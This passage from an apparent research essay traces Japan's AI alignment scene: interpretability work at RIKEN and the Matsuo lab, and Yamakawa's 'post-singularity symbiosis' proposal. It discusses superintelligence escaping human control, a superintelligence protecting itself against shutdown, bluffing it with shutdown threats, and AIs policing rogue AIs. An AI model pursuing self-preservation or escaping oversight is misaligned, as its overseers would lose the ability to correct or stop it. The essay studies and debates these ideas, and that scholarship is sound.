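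The remaining three papers came mainly from university laboratories and public institutes. Minegishi's co-authors included Yutaka Matsuo, who later supervised the translation of the UN panel's report. Another team came from five institutions, including RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics' centre for large language models. These laboratories already studied language models, so examining the models' internals was an obvious next step. Miyanishi, one of the organisers, had a separate poster that day, *Introducing Extrinsic Causality for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Miyanishi, 2025), which tried to extend the field's account of what causes a model's output.

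Kentaro Inui's language research team at RIKEN had come to the subject independently of ALIGN. Its poster, *Natural Language Understanding Team* (Inui, 2025), explains that a mechanistic understanding of generative AI is needed "to ensure safety, fairness, and trustworthiness". These aims resemble J-AISI's definition of AI safety more than the takeover argument in EA Japan's readings. The team published at most of the main international conferences on language processing in 2024, so its members routinely read and wrote in English.

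Worldwide enthusiasm for language models is the best general explanation for the session. Researchers learned the methods by reading English sources directly, and existing laboratories provided their salaries and computers. ALIGN supplied an organiser and a connection to alignment. By mid-2024 it also had a study group on interpretability, which may have prepared some of the participants. The translated essays included no technical papers, so they could have given researchers only a reason to care.

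### Living with a superintelligence that people cannot control

Hiroshi Yamakawa's proposal for "post-singularity symbiosis" differs most from the readings that EA Japan translated. It was the subject of the Japanese article that Kadoi had asked LessWrong's readers to put through a translator. In that article, ALIGN invites researchers to study how humanity could adapt and survive under the dominant influence of a lasting superintelligence, while keeping its present values as far as possible. Yamakawa posted an English version on LessWrong on 20 June 2024. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) also presented the proposal in the JSAI's technical report series.

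The proposal has three premises, which Yamakawa (2024) sets out in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*:

- A superintelligence beyond human control is very likely to arrive, because the technology is advancing and stopping it would be difficult.
- A superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its software and the hardware it runs on, since survival helps with almost any goal.
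- People should accept both points and look for ways to keep as many of their values as they can.

Yamakawa divides the research into three areas. In the first, researchers would analyse what a superintelligence might want, including what use it could have for people. For instance, human culture might help AIs build an ethics, as human game records helped train AlphaGo. Yamakawa also suggests estimating when people would stop being useful. In the second area, researchers would try to influence the superintelligence, perhaps by using simulations to learn how groups of AIs could develop altruism. The third covers human adaptation, such as finding a purpose in life without work.

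Some of these ideas conflict. To make a superintelligence more resilient to accidents and attacks, Yamakawa considers testing it with threats, including pretending that humanity has several ways to switch it off. But the rest of the programme aims for trust and cooperation, which Yamakawa concedes such threats could destroy. A superintelligence would also be hard to bluff, especially since the idea is published online.

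Yamakawa presents the research as a precaution, without claiming that control is certain to fail. The research might turn out to be unnecessary if superintelligence takes more than a century, people decide not to build it, or someone discovers a revolutionary method of control. It is like the lifeboats that a shipping company buys without expecting the ship to sink, except that engineers know how to build a lifeboat, while nobody knows whether people could do anything useful after losing control.

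Of the 23 entries in the proposal's reference list, 17 are English-language works by authors outside Japan, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, and the other six are by Yamakawa. The 17 include Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which had come out only that month, so Yamakawa was following the English debate almost as it happened. Ordinary publishers had produced Japanese editions of several of the older books. None of the 17 is among EA Japan's eight AI texts.

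Much of the argument that control might fail came from reading in English, but the response to it owes more to Yamakawa's earlier work. In 2019, Yamakawa published a paper on how a society of AIs could keep the peace. Yamakawa also leads the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which promotes AI modelled on the brain, and the symbiosis proposal suggests using a brain-like AI as an interpreter between people and a superintelligence. *Life revolution scenario*, an earlier preprint by Yamakawa and Matsuo, went further and proposed handing technological control to a society of digital life forms so that life could continue.

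Yoshinori Okamoto, a lawyer and the third author of the technical report, also had established interests. Okamoto's *AI Alignment as Legal Science* argues that an aligned AI must follow social norms, including the law, as well as its users' intentions. Otherwise, an AI that broke the law on request would count as aligned. Okamoto considers ethics alone too vague because nobody can say exactly when smoking in a hospital waiting room became wrong, whereas anyone can look up when the law banned it. Okamoto therefore proposes a component that checks whether an AI's output is legal before releasing it. Three of the paper's nine references are in English, and six are Okamoto's own Japanese papers, the earliest of which, from 2017, is about intellectual property in training data.

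Foreign visitors are a weak explanation for the symbiosis proposal. Yamakawa attended the March 2023 conference, but he was already due to speak there about machine minds, and ALIGN's webinar with Vanessa Kosoy came after the proposal. The conference did lead to ALIGN, which gave Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto somewhere to work together. American donors funded the conference, but there is no sign that a funder asked for research on symbiosis. That request would have been odd, because the donors mostly wanted to prevent the situation the proposal assumes.

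### The manifesto and the objection to it

Yamakawa later made the proposal more hopeful by introducing a "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis", the idea that advanced AIs might come to hold benevolent values under certain conditions (*Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, 2025). The symbiosis programme needs a hypothesis like this because its second premise gives a superintelligence a reason to protect itself, but no reason to protect people.

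In June 2025 Yamakawa asked people to sign a one-sentence statement, announced on LessWrong as *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*. The statement calls symbiosis between diverse intelligences humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future. The announcement contrasts this with a Western emphasis on guardrails and alignment, which it says may stop working as AIs become more capable. It also appeals to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots as companions.

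One reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would first require solving alignment or control, because otherwise the AI could do something catastrophic and eventually would. Another reader defended Yamakawa, arguing that the manifesto supports more work on control and does not promise equality, since Yamakawa accepts that people would have little to offer an all-powerful AI. The defender thought symbiosis research could make the worst outcomes less likely if a superintelligence turned out neither fully aligned nor fully hostile.

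Partial failure does deserve study, but this defence does not fully answer the objection. The announcement describes humans and AIs pursuing well-being "on equal terms", although the sentence people are asked to sign leaves this out. More importantly, a method that reliably made AIs altruistic would solve alignment. Yamakawa hopes that good values will develop through interaction among AIs, whereas most Western researchers try to train them in directly. The methods differ, but both depend on knowing what makes a powerful system care about people, and without that knowledge symbiosis offers no more than control does.

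Later proposals are more practical. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa proposes an "immune system" of friendly AIs that watch for rogue ones, and a treaty under which people and AIs defend each other. The immune system would be a form of control exercised by machines instead of people. It fits best in Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, where no single AI can overpower the rest.

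On 1 January 2026 ALIGN set up an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter as a permanent body for the work, with Yamakawa as chair. AI Alignment Network's *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (2026) lists 13 other council members, whose backgrounds include legal philosophy, phenomenology, computational neuroscience and the sociology of risk. One is Taniguchi, and another posts about AI risk on X under the name bioshok. The chapter asks for donations as well as collaborators, so the council members are unlikely to have joined for money.

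This work drew little notice on LessWrong, the English-language forum. Six of Yamakawa's posts there between June 2024 and August 2025 have scores from −7 to 19, and the original symbiosis proposal has six points. Okamoto's *Examples of Proposed Concepts* explains that most of the research is in Japanese, which is very distant from English, and offers AI translations into several languages. A workshop on symbiosis in March 2025 at AAAI, a large American AI conference, was a more promising way to find readers, since attendees could question the authors in person.

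### Established researchers and newcomers

Translation is a weak explanation for why established researchers took up any of the three lines of work. Watanabe, Inui, Takahashi and Yamakawa had published in English or cited English sources for years, so a Japanese version of Cotra's essay might have saved them only a little time. Each continued with a subject they already knew. For some of them, alignment was a new application or a new name for an old concern, and it gave ALIGN's members a reason to meet.

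Newcomers could have needed more help, because a student choosing a research topic does not yet know which English blogs to read and may find long arguments in a second language discouraging. Minegishi's career shows how translations might have influenced a newcomer. The biography in Minegishi (2026), a set of Japanese slides on interpretability, lists a master's degree and the first year of a doctorate in the laboratory run by Matsuo and Yusuke Iwasawa. Minegishi probably began the master's course in April 2023, a few months before EA Japan posted its AI readings.

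The slides, however, suggest other influences. They describe interpretability research as a way to satisfy curiosity, and Minegishi's own papers study topics such as how models handle words with several meanings. The laboratory seems a more likely source of these interests than an essay on AI takeover. It also produced teaching material in Japanese. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Tawatsuji took colleagues through an English review from the University of Amsterdam, explaining its purpose in Japanese but keeping the technical headings in English. Students who heard the talk would have learned the vocabulary they needed to read the original papers.

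Japanese material of this kind plausibly brought people into the field, though nobody seems to have asked them what they read first. It was also more practical than EA Japan's version of Todd's career review, which recommended employers in California and Britain. A student attending the 2025 JSAI session could find possible supervisors in Tokyo and Nara from the names on the programme.
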